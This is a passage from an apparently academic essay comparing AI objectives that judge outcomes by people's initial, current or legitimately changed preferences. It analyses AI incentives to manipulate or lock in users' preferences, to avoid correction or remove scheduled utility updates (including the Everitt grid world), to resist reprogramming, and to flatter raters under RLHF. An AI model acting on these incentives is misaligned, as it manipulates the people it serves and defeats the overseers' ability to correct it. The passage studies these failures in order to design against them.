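Carroll and colleagues test the initial-reward objective with a case they call the writer's curse, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the case, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life.

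An AI that judges by the first Derek's preferences will get him to become a poet and then encourage him to remain one forever. The later Derek rates this at −10 a step. After 100 steps his ratings add up to −1,000, but the AI's total includes none of them. The AI's best plan would be the same even if he rated each step at −10,000.

The AI has also changed what Derek wants. At the start he longed to write poetry, and now he wants to stop. This counts as an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition, although the AI gains nothing from his new aversion. The aversion is a side effect of the life that Derek ranked highest at the start.

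A defender of the snapshot can reply that Derek accepted the unhappiness in advance. Many people knowingly accept miserable training to become surgeons or distance runners, and a coach who gave up whenever they wanted to stop would be no use to them. This answers part of the objection, but coming to hate poetry is different from being unhappy, and Derek may never have considered that possibility. Hibbard's design would at least make him consider it, because Derek as he was at launch would explore the poet's life before rating it. If what he saw put him off, the AI would have no reason to push him, but if he still wanted that life, the later Derek would have no way out of it.

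### Holding people to old opinions

Derek's AI moves him away from his original preferences, but a snapshot can also cause lock-in, where the AI holds people to preferences they have outgrown or would otherwise outgrow. Carroll and colleagues show this with Bob by changing only his starting state. If Bob is already a believer when the AI takes its snapshot, the AI's best plan is to show him conspiracy material at every step. If he recovers by chance and now finds the material repellent, the AI will turn him back into a believer, because it still scores outcomes by the preferences he had as a believer.

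They also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The developers learn a model of what Charlie approves of at the start, then train the chatbot to score well by that model over long conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. This objective suits therapy especially badly because therapy is supposed to change how clients see things.

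Lock-in isn't always a fault, since it protects Bob if his snapshot dates from before he believed any conspiracy theories. But a snapshot preserves prejudices as firmly as principles. Hibbard concludes in his book that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems kept running the world by values that humanity no longer held.

Another weakness of this view is that it relies on people's opinions about unfamiliar things. Someone in 1800 who heard that surgeons would one day put a dead stranger's heart into a living patient might well have rated that future near zero. People today have just as little experience of uploading or of editing an adult's preferences. Their views may be confident, but they come mostly from fiction and first impressions. Using a snapshot of preferences from the 2020s would mean basing later decisions about these technologies on those views, even though people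 by then might know the technologies well. The mismatch would grow as the world changed in more ways unfamiliar to people in the 2020s. Averaging people's preferences over several decades would only slow this down.

Hibbard's simulated tour partly answers this, because the person from 1800 could meet the heart patient and see her playing with her grandchildren. But a short visit may not be enough to judge a way of life, and a long enough one might change the visitor's values. The person giving the rating would then no longer be quite the person in the snapshot.

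### Alterations that the snapshot allows

A snapshot target allows an AI to tamper with people in any way that leads to a future their earlier selves rate highly enough.

Judging by people's initial preferences can still favor changing them, and sometimes that is the view's appeal. A man who wishes he didn't lose his temper with his children might give a high rating to a future in which an implant has calmed him. In other cases, one person's initial preferences favor changing someone else. If only Nora's preferences count and she wants a quiet house, an AI could satisfy her by editing her neighbors to dislike music.

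Putting the neighbors on the list helps, but it doesn't guarantee their safety. Suppose ten people live on a street, one of them plays the drums, and all ten rate ordinary life there 0.6. If the AI edits the drummer to lose interest in drumming, the other nine rate their quieter lives 0.8, and the drummer as of the launch date rates the edited life 0. The average rises from 0.6 to 0.72, so the AI favors the edit. Hibbard's function f may not prevent this. If f is the square root, the score still rises, from about 0.77 to 0.80. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 1 stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also means the drummer can't object more strongly than by giving a 0.

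Hibbard argued in 2012 that the agent wouldn't take unintended actions that a large majority of people abhorred. As the drummer's street shows, this does little to protect a minority. Still, many people may be horrified by the idea of editing a neighbor's brain, and would give the quiet street a low rating if they learned how it became quiet. Whether they learn this depends on what the simulation shows them. A visitor who sees only a peaceful street and a contented ex-drummer could easily miss the edit.

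The design's protection against tampering depends on how people would rate such futures if they did understand them, which is also uncertain. Looking back in 2019, Hibbard called this "an interesting question" but did not answer it.

### The problem of updating

The obvious cure for lock-in is to take a new snapshot from time to time. In 2012, Hibbard saw reasons to do so, since people's values develop and new people are born, but also saw risks in letting the agent's utility function change, and left the question open. By 2015, Hibbard had decided that the agent must update, because values badly out of step with humanity's were the bigger risk. The people already on the list would decide by consensus which newcomers to add. (A designer might prefer a more stable criterion, such as the human genome.)

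Updating also makes it harder to decide how to count the dead. Suppose three people rate their lives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, an average of 0.7. If the agent expected the third person to be dropped from the calculation at death, it would expect the average to rise to 0.9 and so have a reason to cause the death. Hibbard's book therefore keeps the dead in the calculation with a rating of 0, so the death would lower the average to 0.6.

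A more serious problem is that an AI that maximizes today's snapshot may gain by preventing the next one from differing. Suppose Nora's AI plans ten years ahead and will take a new snapshot after five. It predicts that by then, if left to herself, she will have lost interest in fiction and taken up gardening. Today's Nora rates a year of help with her novels 0.6 and a year of help with a garden 0.2. If the AI lets her change, it expects 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 = 4.0 points by today's standards. If it could instead keep her away from gardens and gardeners, and doing so would lose 0.05 points in each of the first five years, it would expect 5 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.6 = 5.75. An AI designed to keep up with changes in Nora's preferences therefore scores higher by preventing those changes.

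The AI might also modify its own program. Hibbard points out that an agent may calculate that removing the scheduled updates would best maximize its current utility function. Writing the updates into the agent's definition doesn't prevent this, because the definition then conflicts with what would maximize the utility function.

Everitt and colleagues built a small grid world that shows the same conflict. An agent can push rocks or diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but by mistake the initial reward function favors rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees how the correction would change its later behavior, avoids the user and collects rocks. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its reward function is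 to preserve it.

### Replies open to a defender

One reply, described by Everitt and colleagues, is to build an agent that plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions, even though the function may change. In the grid world, this agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds. The researchers note that Q-learning, a common training method, may naturally produce such agents.

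One drawback is that the agent can contradict itself, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Another is that it has no reason to protect the update from accidents. If an advertiser set out to change Nora's tastes just before the next snapshot, this AI wouldn't count the resulting change in its own goal as a loss.

The reply also works better for a reward function stored in a computer than for people's preferences. The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's behavior, but Nora's preferences also affect the world because she acts on them. Suppose help with her novels still earned 0.6 points per year after she lost interest in them. An AI that ignored updates would then leave her alone, because it would expect 6.0 points from doing so and 5.75 from interfering. But the AI can't help publish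 novels she doesn't write, so those later years might earn less. If they earned only 0.3 points each, leaving her alone would total 4.5, and the AI would again do better by keeping her from gardening.

A defender could instead have the AI plan only as far as the next update. Over five years, leaving Nora alone earns 3.0 and interfering earns 2.75, so the AI has no reason to interfere. But it would also ignore year six, and might spend all her savings on publicity in year five. Each new snapshot would also capture Nora as the previous plan had left her. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that if the AI is retrained once Bob is a believer, he will just ask for conspiracy theories again.

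Hibbard's own solution, in the 2015 book, has two parts. The first changes how the agent plans. The agent learns from its record how much value its past actions turned out to have, as people's values and its own model developed, and it chooses its next action on that basis rather than by looking ahead with its current utility function. The updates become part of what the agent learns to predict, so it has no separate utility function that would favor removing them.

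That alone would bring back the reason to make people easier to please, so the second part is a filter. For each past action, the agent compares how people rated the resulting stretch of history by the values they held just before the action with how they rate the same stretch by the values they held at later dates. Suppose the earlier values give 0.6 and the values at three later dates give 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The differences are −0.2, 0 and +0.1. Hibbard offers three possible rules:

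- No difference may be above zero. This action fails, because of the +0.1.
- The differences may not add up to more than zero. This action passes, with −0.1.
- The differences may not add up to more than zero when later dates count for more. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the sum is −0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.1, so this action fails.

The designers choose one rule, and the agent gives an action that breaks it a value of zero.

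The filter would catch the edit that leaves Nora delighted with everything. It would also catch the work of a good music teacher, whose pupils come to value the lessons more than they did at first. It may even attribute ordinary growing up to the agent, because it compares people before and after an action and ignores how they would have changed anyway. But it lets through changes that make people harder to please. An AI under this filter would tend to avoid improving people's tastes, which brings back some of the lock-in that the updates were meant to fix.

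The remaining reply is that people may not want an AI to hold them to their present opinions. If Nora at launch saw a future in which her AI had steered her away from every new interest for 40 years, she might rate it very low, which would give the AI a reason to leave her free to develop new interests. This works only to the extent that people want that freedom and the objective can record that wish. The reward functions in Carroll and colleagues' model cannot record it directly. Many people also want some of their values to last, and parents often hope their children will keep the family's faith. But if people at the start do want their later selves to decide, an AI that faithfully serves their starting preferences must give those later selves authority over what it does.

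## Second view: judge by people as they are at each moment

The second view gives people's later selves authority from the outset, whatever their earlier selves wanted. The AI's target follows people's preferences as they change, so the AI can gain by changing those preferences. Defenders of this view think it would be worse to let earlier selves overrule later ones.

### The case for the living

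If we judge an AI by a snapshot of people's preferences, those preferences override what people want after they have changed their minds, even if everyone in the earlier generation is dead.

Suppose that by 2150 nearly everyone thinks it wrong to raise animals for food, but the AI's snapshot dates from the 2020s. The AI would keep building livestock farms and would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to reprogram it. If it were far more capable than its users, they would fail to stop it. It might even avoid a visible fight by steering the culture away from the change decades earlier, much as Nora's AI could keep her away from gardens. Defenders of a permanent snapshot can't easily let later generations overrule it, because then it wouldn't protect anything for long. But without that power, later generations don't control their own future.

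The people holding the veto would also have prejudices, and many would have had little schooling. Including everyone who has ever lived would probably make this worse, since only about one in 14 of them is alive today and most of the rest lived before modern science.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* warns that very stable institutions could threaten humanity's whole future if they carried out poorly chosen and inflexible values. It also says that some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values and liberal democracy to survive. This second point counts against a following target, because an AI with that target would serve a society that had turned against democracy as readily as one that valued it.

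A more practical argument is that society would keep updating its AI, if it still could, whatever the first designers intended. An AI that served the values of 50 years ago would be like a company that still sold the products of 50 years ago without asking its customers what they wanted. Each generation would see its own values as the sensible ones and ask for an AI that shared them. If people then decided to alter themselves, they would want the AI to serve the people they had become. Repeated retraining could therefore make the AI's target follow people's current values, even if nobody chose that as a principle. This forecast may well be right, but it doesn't show that the result would be good.

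Defenders also point out that people learn. A man might want everyone to flourish but believe that members of another group aren't fully human, then drop that belief after getting to know some of them. A snapshot of his earlier opinions would miss this improvement, but one that corrected his factual errors could allow for it, because his underlying aim hasn't changed. To support a target that follows people as they change, defenders need cases in which a change of aims is itself worth respecting. Parenthood may be one. Some people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child come to value it above almost everything else, and it is hard to name a false belief that they have corrected.

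### Whether the earlier or the later person decides

Philosophers have long asked the same question about individual lives. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it would be strange for people to decide partly by what they wanted ten years ago. If Brandt is right, an AI that ignores people's former preferences is doing what a sensible person would do.

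A story by Derek Parfit counts against this view. Pyotr, a young Russian count and a socialist, signs a document that will give his inheritance to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, whereas a following target would have her agree. Some of the story's force may come from the peasants, who would lose the land if she agreed. But Pyotr also foresaw this change in himself and regarded it as a corruption, and a following target takes no account of that.

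Even someone who agrees with Brandt needs to know when a person's values have really changed. In an example that Pettigrew develops, Bill has been an atheist all his life and has valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed, he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew suggests that Bill's values probably haven't changed and that fear is interfering with his choice. Brenda converts after days in front of a Michelangelo sculpture, when she expects to live for many years. A car accident then leaves her dying, and she also asks for a priest. Her request seems to reflect what she now values. An AI with a following target would have to tell these two requests apart, so it couldn't simply do whatever people had most recently asked.

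Pettigrew also argues that former selves can have a claim on the present one. In one example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and she gave up time with friends to practice and to study for a job that would support her music. Two weeks ago, she lost interest in music and became devoted to particle physics. Her earlier studying won her a university place in physics. Pettigrew thinks it is at least reasonable for her to give some weight to the ambition behind those sacrifices, much as a granddaughter might consider the wishes of a grandmother who gave up a great deal to educate her.

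*The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) summarizes a further difficulty, which the philosopher L. A. Paul raised. Some experiences, such as tasting a durian, teach people what something is like when they couldn't have known beforehand. Some also change a core part of who a person is, including what they value. Paul calls an experience that does both *transformative*, and having a child can be one. People don't know what they are judging until they have had the experience, and by then they judge it by values that the experience gave them.

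Pettigrew replies that people can treat their own future tastes as one more uncertainty, and estimate them from testimony and statistics about others who have made the same choice. That is feasible for parenthood, because billions of people have had children, but the first person to have an AI edit her preferences would have no such evidence.

### Giving each self a share of the decision

Estimating future values still leaves open how much they should count against present ones. Pettigrew compares a person to a company whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its current chief executive. The value of an option is a weighted average:

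V = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ is the rating that the self at time i gives to the life the option leads to, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. A snapshot gives all the weight to the starting self. A following target doesn't fit the formula exactly, because with a following target each self rates only its own moment, not the whole life.

Giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves can have the odd effect of favoring a choice because it would change her values. Suppose Aneri is choosing between the police and a job in conservation, and her past and present selves both rate life in the police 2 and life in conservation 6. Psychological research suggests that police training changes people's values to fit the job, so after joining she would rate police life 18. If she chose conservation, she would still rate that life 6. With equal weights, the police career averages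 (2 + 2 + 18) / 3, or about 7.3, which is higher than conservation's average of 6.

Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection, because giving selves equal weight implies that people should fit their values to their circumstances. If the choice were between life under an oppressive government and successful reform, instead of between police work and conservation, the same calculation would imply that people should learn to love the oppression, even when they could have reduced it. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He proposes giving a self less weight the more its values differ from those of the present self, counting only values that bear on the decision. Aneri should then join the police only if her police-officer self has more than a quarter of the weight.

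This would give Nora some protection. If an AI judged the years after the edit by a weighted average of the original Nora's rating (0.2) and the edited Nora's (0.95), the edit would score higher than ordinary service only if the edited Nora's rating had more than about 53% of the weight. Under Pettigrew's rule, the more drastically the AI changed her, the less her new enthusiasm would count.

But the rule measures distance from the present self, which changes over time, so an AI could stay within the rule by changing Nora in many small steps. Pettigrew's theory is also about how people should choose for themselves, not about letting someone else choose for them. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short statement of the theory, holds that duties to other selves limit the weights but don't fix them exactly. A person can choose the exact weights by deciding what sort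 of life she wants, but an AI's designers would have to choose them for her.

Applying the weights also requires ratings on a common scale. Pettigrew bases his ratings on gambles. If the best outcome scores 10 and the worst 0, and someone is indifferent between a trip to Italy and a 75% chance of the best outcome (with a 25% chance of the worst), the trip scores 7.5. Randell objects that this method fails when risk is part of what makes an experience worthwhile. Mountaineers, for example, wouldn't value a perfectly safe climb in the same way. If some life-changing choices are like this, as Randell argues, gambles over guaranteed outcomes won't measure their value correctly.

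### Whether a contented altered person has lost anything

According to one theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. On this theory, we can help people by changing the world or by changing what they want. People already pay for the second kind of help when they buy Ozempic and similar drugs, which make them want less food, and many are glad of the change. The edited Nora gets nearly everything she wants and has no wish to go back, and the original Nora no longer exists as she was. A defender of this view can therefore ask who has lost anything.

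The main objection is that the AI has changed the person doing the judging. A student who bribes her examiner gets higher marks, but they no longer show that her essays are good. Nora's 0.95 is equally poor evidence that the edit benefited her, because the edit was designed to produce high ratings.

A defender can reply that this comparison assumes the ratings can be wrong. An essay can be bad whatever mark it receives. But if a good life is just one in which people get what they want, Nora's rating is true, because there is no separate benefit for her to misjudge.

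Opponents can accept that theory and still object. If satisfying preferences is what matters, the original Nora's wish for a publisher mattered too, and the edit left it unfulfilled. Her wish can count even though she is no longer around to mind. Pettigrew holds that we can benefit or harm even the dead, since benefiting people means bringing the world closer to what they reasonably valued, whether or not they ever find out. Defenders answer that ordinary life leaves many wishes unfulfilled. The philosopher Richard Hare gives the example of a boy who longs to drive trains and grows up to study Greek literature, and it would be strange to say that his education harmed him.

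Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) tries to separate such cases by how the new preference arose. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster uses the term *adaptive preference formation* for cases like this, where a lack of options changes what people want without their intending it. He contrasts it with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics advised. He was criticizing utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes it no longer wants, and Elster thought a theory of justice should not accept this so easily.

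Donald Bruckner (2009) argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test depends on the person's own appraisal of the preference. If a runner loses the use of her legs, comes to love chess, and stands by that love after thinking about it, its origin in misfortune seems a poor reason to discount it.

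*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences rest on a mistake, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. For example, a man who wanted "freedom" at work might lose his job and start to call his empty days freedom. His reason would seem the same, but he would be using the word for something else.

Nora's case differs from all of these because her AI gains from the change, scoring higher when she comes to want less. Nobody put the grapes out of reach to profit from the fox's new opinion. The AI could also edit how Nora appraises her new preferences. Bruckner's test therefore looks more reliable for preferences that people form in response to misfortune than for preferences an AI has chosen for them.

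The defenders seem right about how to treat Nora after the edit. Denying her what she now enjoys, for the sake of a novelist who no longer exists, would make her miserable and might not bring the novelist back. But that is a reason to be kind to her afterward, not a reason to edit her in the first place. An AI with a following target can't make this distinction, because it uses the edited Nora's ratings to decide both how to serve her and whether to create her.

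### Trusting hindsight

People often misjudge things they haven't tried, so their last opinion may be their best informed. An objective built on this idea scores the whole of a period by the preferences people have at its end. Carroll and colleagues call it the final-reward objective:

Total = R(θ_H; s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(θ_H; s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(θ_H; s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Every term uses θ_H, the person's cognitive state after the last of the H steps. If the AI influences Bob, the original Bob never scores anything, so the initial −100 that discouraged influence disappears. Over a single step, showing him conspiracy material turns him into a believer, who scores that step +100. If the AI does nothing, Bob stays as he was and scores the step +10. Influencing him therefore scores higher even at a horizon of one, so shortening the horizon can't prevent it.

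For the same reason, the edited Nora might look back fondly on the year she was ill and angry. If she also rated that year 0.95, the edit would beat ordinary service after one year instead of three. The AI could even neglect her for nine years and edit her in the tenth, as long as the new Nora rated the neglect highly.

Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between this view and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, and training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. An answer that flatters readers or hides errors can influence the judgment that determines its reward. Developers therefore have a reason to look for flattery and hidden errors even in systems trained on single replies.

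Hindsight can also mislead people when no AI is involved. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, but the risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but her future gladness is plainly a bad reason not to wait.

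Pettigrew finds two faults in Deborah's reasoning. She ignores her values at the time of the choice, and she makes the wrong comparison. She asks whether she would later prefer the child she has to the one she might have had. She should instead compare how highly she would rate her life if she conceived now with how highly she would rate it if she waited, using the values she would later have in each case.

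Pettigrew illustrates the point with two imaginary menus. One includes a pill that makes diners love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The other includes a pill that makes them hate both, though the ice cream slightly less, followed by the ice cream. He recommends the sorbet menu, even though diners who choose it will wish they had ice cream.

The final-reward objective gets this comparison right, since it rates each plan by the preferences the person would have after that plan. But it ignores the person's values at the time of the choice, which were Deborah's reason to wait. Judging by the menus, an AI with this objective would also give out whichever pill produced the higher ratings. This is harmless when the preferences are about desserts, but less so when they are about Nora's ambitions.

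### Averaging over many years

A more cautious proposal would judge each year by people's average preferences over a long period, such as the previous 30 years. A brief panic or a successful advertising campaign would then have little effect on the AI's target.

Averaging would make Nora's edit take longer to beat ordinary service. Suppose her AI scores each year by the average rating that her selves from the latest ten years would give it. The year of the edit still scores 0. In the following year, nine of those selves are the original Nora and one is the edited Nora, so the average is 0.275. Each later year replaces one more original self with an edited one and adds 0.075, until no original selves remain. The edit now takes 13 years to beat ordinary service, instead of three under a plain following target. With a 30-year average, it takes 34. Each extra year of averaging adds roughly one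 year to the wait, so an AI that plans far enough ahead still makes the edit.

The same is true of changes that nobody plans. If a society's preferences drift steadily in one direction, a 30-year average follows about 15 years behind, however far they go. If they wander at random, the average wanders too, and its typical distance from the starting point keeps growing as if the wandering had begun about 20 years later. Averaging over all the years since launch doesn't stop this either. Under a steady drift, that average keeps moving at half the speed of people's preferences.

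Averaging also makes an AI slow to respond to changes that people have good reasons to make. If a society gave up a prejudice this year, an AI using a 30-year average would give the old opinion most of the weight for almost 15 more years. A short delay might still help by giving people time to notice that an AI was changing them, but only if they could still correct the AI and still wanted to.

Stopping the drift would require pulling the target back toward a fixed point, for example by permanently giving people's original preferences a share of the weight. For Nora's edit to bring no net gain over any horizon, the original Nora would have to keep about 47% of the weight in every future year. A share that large would give back much of the veto that a following target was meant to take from people at the launch date.

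## Third view: count only changes that were unmanipulated or endorsed

Defenders of a third view want the AI to count some changes in Nora's preferences but not others, whereas a snapshot target ignores every change and a following target accepts every change. If Nora comes to love gardening by trying it, the AI should follow her new preference. If the AI manipulated her into a new enthusiasm, it should not count that enthusiasm in its own favor.

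Preference scores alone can't determine which changes should count, because Bob's and Diana's scores are identical. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single AI that could face either of them. If it should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana to exercise, no formula based only on the scores can be right in both cases. A fuller description of the two cases might include the difference, but they doubt that designers could get everything relevant out of people as ratings. On the third view, the difference lies in how a change came about and what the person thinks of it.

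### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Ammann's (2023) *1. Premise one*, the first in a series of posts on this subject, claims that human values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that people's values change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. It concludes that designers need to avoid both AI that causes illegitimate changes and AI that prevents legitimate ones.

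Plenty of evidence shows that values change. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. Large international surveys also show differences in values between generations, which are closely linked to economic security and stable institutions.

A later post, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, defines a value change as illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to determine the process and correct its course. Suppose two men give up meat. Luis visits farms, reads arguments on both sides and tries going without for a month, and he could go back at any point. Marco joins a sect that deprives him of sleep and keeps him from his family until the sight of meat terrifies him. Both end up with the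 same conviction, but only Luis's change is legitimate. We can judge this without deciding whether eating meat is wrong, which makes the criterion attractive to designers who don't know which values are right.

Luis doesn't need to know in advance what he will come to value. He may start with only a vague sense that he is missing something, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason. This partly answers Paul's worry that people can't judge a transformative experience until it has changed them. They can judge each stage as they reach it, as long as they can still turn back.

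Legitimacy is probably a matter of degree, and many cases fall between Luis and Marco. If a video feed had gradually turned Luis against meat, nobody would have forced him, but the company would have chosen what he saw and in what order. The post considers it illegitimate for a platform to steer its users this way, because they play no meaningful part in the change and the design makes it harder for them to correct course. A single viewer's case seems less clear, since he may have welcomed the videos and could have closed the app.

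The post also explains how an AI could cause bad changes without malice. An assistant has to guess what its user wants, and it can guess better either by learning more about him or by making him easier to predict. It might narrow his tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. A commenter who has worked on this problem replied that an AI might sometimes do better by constantly changing someone's wishes than by making them predictable, as long as each new wish was easy to satisfy. The commenter also argued that good intentions wouldn't solve the problem, because even a wholly benevolent company would have to specify which changes are legitimate, and nobody knows how to do that exactly.

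An AI can also block a good change without intending to. Suppose Nora's AI plans her evenings from a list of things she has said she values, which includes novels and quiet but not gardens. She never discovers that she likes gardening. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a similar effect, called value collapse, in people who adopt a simple measure of what they care about. A student who aims for a high grade average may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, which the average doesn't measure, and so may never learn that it was a poor measure. People have often been wrong about what is worth wanting, so they have good reason to leave room for changing their minds.

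The criterion rules out some changes that nearly everyone would welcome. A button that made everybody on Earth peaceful overnight would fail it, since nobody could take part in the change or stop it. Read strictly, the criterion also excludes any operation that a surgeon can't abandon halfway, even if the patient has begged for it. A designer could relax it by accepting informed agreement in advance, but then the AI would have to determine whether somebody had really agreed.

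### Comparing with a world without the AI

Instead of judging the process, an AI could compare a person with how she would have turned out under the inaction baseline. Carroll and colleagues analyze two objectives built on this comparison. The *natural-shifts* objective uses the baseline to decide who does the scoring:

Total = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

At each step, the AI rates what actually happens by the preferences the person would have had by then without manipulation. If it is unsure how she would have developed, it takes a weighted average of the possible ratings. For example, it might give 70% of the weight to a Nora who gardens and 30% to a Nora who writes novels.

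This view removes the AI's reason to keep Nora away from gardens. In the case where she would switch to gardening after five years, suppose that as a gardener she would rate help with her garden 0.6 and help with novels 0.2. If the AI leaves her alone and helps with each interest in turn, it scores 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 over ten years. If it interferes, it scores 5 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.75, because the last five years are still rated by the gardener she would have become. The AI has no incentive to make the contentment edit either, since an unedited Nora rates its results.

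Bob also does better than he would under a snapshot taken while he was a believer. Without the AI, he would recover after one step, so the believing Bob scores only the first step and the recovered Bob scores the rest. The AI's best plan is to show him conspiracy material once more, which earns +100, and then stop. This still prolongs his belief by a step, but an AI optimizing for the snapshot would prolong it indefinitely.

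One of the researchers behind the natural-shifts idea, commenting on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, concedes that it might prevent an AI from bringing about beneficial changes, but argues that it guarantees the AI's effect isn't arbitrarily bad. The case of Derek, the would-be poet, shows how limited that guarantee is. Without the AI, Derek would never have tried the poet's life and would have gone on longing to write poetry. The objective evaluates outcomes by those preferences, so it favors pushing him into that life and gives no weight to his later misery.

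The *constrained* objective, which is Carroll and colleagues' own, forbids influence outright. It maximizes the same total as a following target, but only over policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

This rule is so strict that even serving Nora breakfast breaks it, because breakfast leaves her full. A designer could apply the rule only to her deeper values, but would then need a reliable way to separate those from everything else that affects her ratings, which Carroll and colleagues think is very hard. In most of their examples, doing nothing is the only plan this objective favors.

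Both objectives also assume that the inaction baseline is worth preserving. A man might drink more each year if left alone. The natural-shifts objective would score the later years by the preferences he would have had as a heavier drinker, which may favor an AI that brings him whiskey. Under the constrained objective, the AI can't help him stop. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence, and that protecting their agency may require intervention.

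The baseline is also hard to define. For a single app, a company can compare users with similar people who don't have it. But if AI systems help to run the schools, the news and the shops, nobody can say much about how Nora would have developed in the same society without them. The designers could instead imagine removing one system and keeping the rest. Suppose three feeds show Bob conspiracy theories, and any one would be enough to convince him. He would still come to believe them if any one feed were removed, so by this measure none of the three influenced him.

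Carroll and colleagues reply that the baseline remains useful for theory, and that designers should be especially cautious about influence wherever it is hard to pin down. This advice is reasonable but doesn't supply the missing comparison. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting, so a designer might compare an AI tutor with a human one, which seems more practical than comparing it with no teaching at all. It also lets whoever chooses the baseline decide which influences count as normal.

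### Asking the person

A simpler approach is to ask people whether they approve of a change. The AI can ask beforehand, to hear from the person who would be changed, or afterward, when the person knows what the change is like. The two answers can differ, as Diana's do before and after her workout.

Diana could avoid the conflict by giving her trainer a rule on a good day, such as "push me when I'm tired, but never by making me ashamed of my body." This is a *meta-preference*, a preference about how one's preferences may change. Unlike approval of a particular change, it can cover methods and situations that nobody has thought of yet.

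Carroll and colleagues suggest recording meta-preferences in the changing-reward model by letting reward functions score moves from one reward function to another. Suppose the original Bob scores his own conversion into a believer at −10,000. If the AI simply adds this to its total, influence earns 100H − 10,200 over H steps and inaction earns 10H, so converting him gives the higher total once H reaches 114. A meta-preference reliably protects Bob only if the AI treats it as a rule that no later gain can outweigh.

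Under another test, a change counts if it does the person no psychological or epistemic damage, whether or not anyone approves of it. Such damage includes trauma and any loss of memory, reasoning or accurate belief. The test rules out changes made through terror or systematic lying, but it allows a precise edit of what someone cares about.

### A veto for every reachable self

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that avoids deciding which influence is legitimate. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction:

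EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ

Here EU(θ, π) is the expected total score of policy π when θ is used to score every step. A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring. The *ParetoUD* objective is to find a policy that meets the condition above and that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

ParetoUD permits influence when all the selves agree. Suppose Ines is considering Portuguese lessons. Before learning the language, she would rate each year with lessons 0.6 and each year without them 0.5. Once fluent, she would rate them 0.9 and 0.5. Both selves prefer the lessons, so the AI may teach her, even if this changes what she enjoys. An intensive course that the two selves rated 0.55 and 0.95 would also qualify. ParetoUD doesn't choose between the two courses, because her earlier self prefers the regular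 lessons and her fluent self prefers the intensive course.

ParetoUD also avoids the scale problem, because each self only compares the plan with inaction. No self can outvote another by feeling more strongly.

The drawback is that one self's objection can block all influence. The original Bob objects to any conspiracy material, so the AI can only leave him alone. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so her trainer can never nudge her. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may be the only permissible policy in many settings, and suggest that designers then ask whether to build the system at all. That is a fair response for a feed that would radicalize Bob, but it is harder to accept for a fitness coach or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want it to influence them.

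The problem gets worse as the AI gains more ways to change people, because fewer plans will satisfy every self it could produce. An AI that can edit brains could turn Nora into someone who detests books, and that Nora would prefer inaction to any plan that gets novels published. Her preference would rule out those plans even if the AI never created her. The designers could ignore selves that only manipulation would produce, but they would then need an account of legitimate change, and ParetoUD was meant to work without one.

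### Four changes compared

Four cases show how far the tests disagree:

- A betting app gets Omar addicted to gambling, which he would never have taken up otherwise.
- Priya asks an AI tutor to teach her ecology, and comes to care about wetlands she used to regard as wasteland.
- Sam asks an AI to edit out his craving for cigarettes.
- Nora's AI edits her without asking, so that she is content with very little.

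Suppose all four have told their AI systems that they want to be free to learn and drop bad habits, but that nobody may give them new wants without their knowledge.

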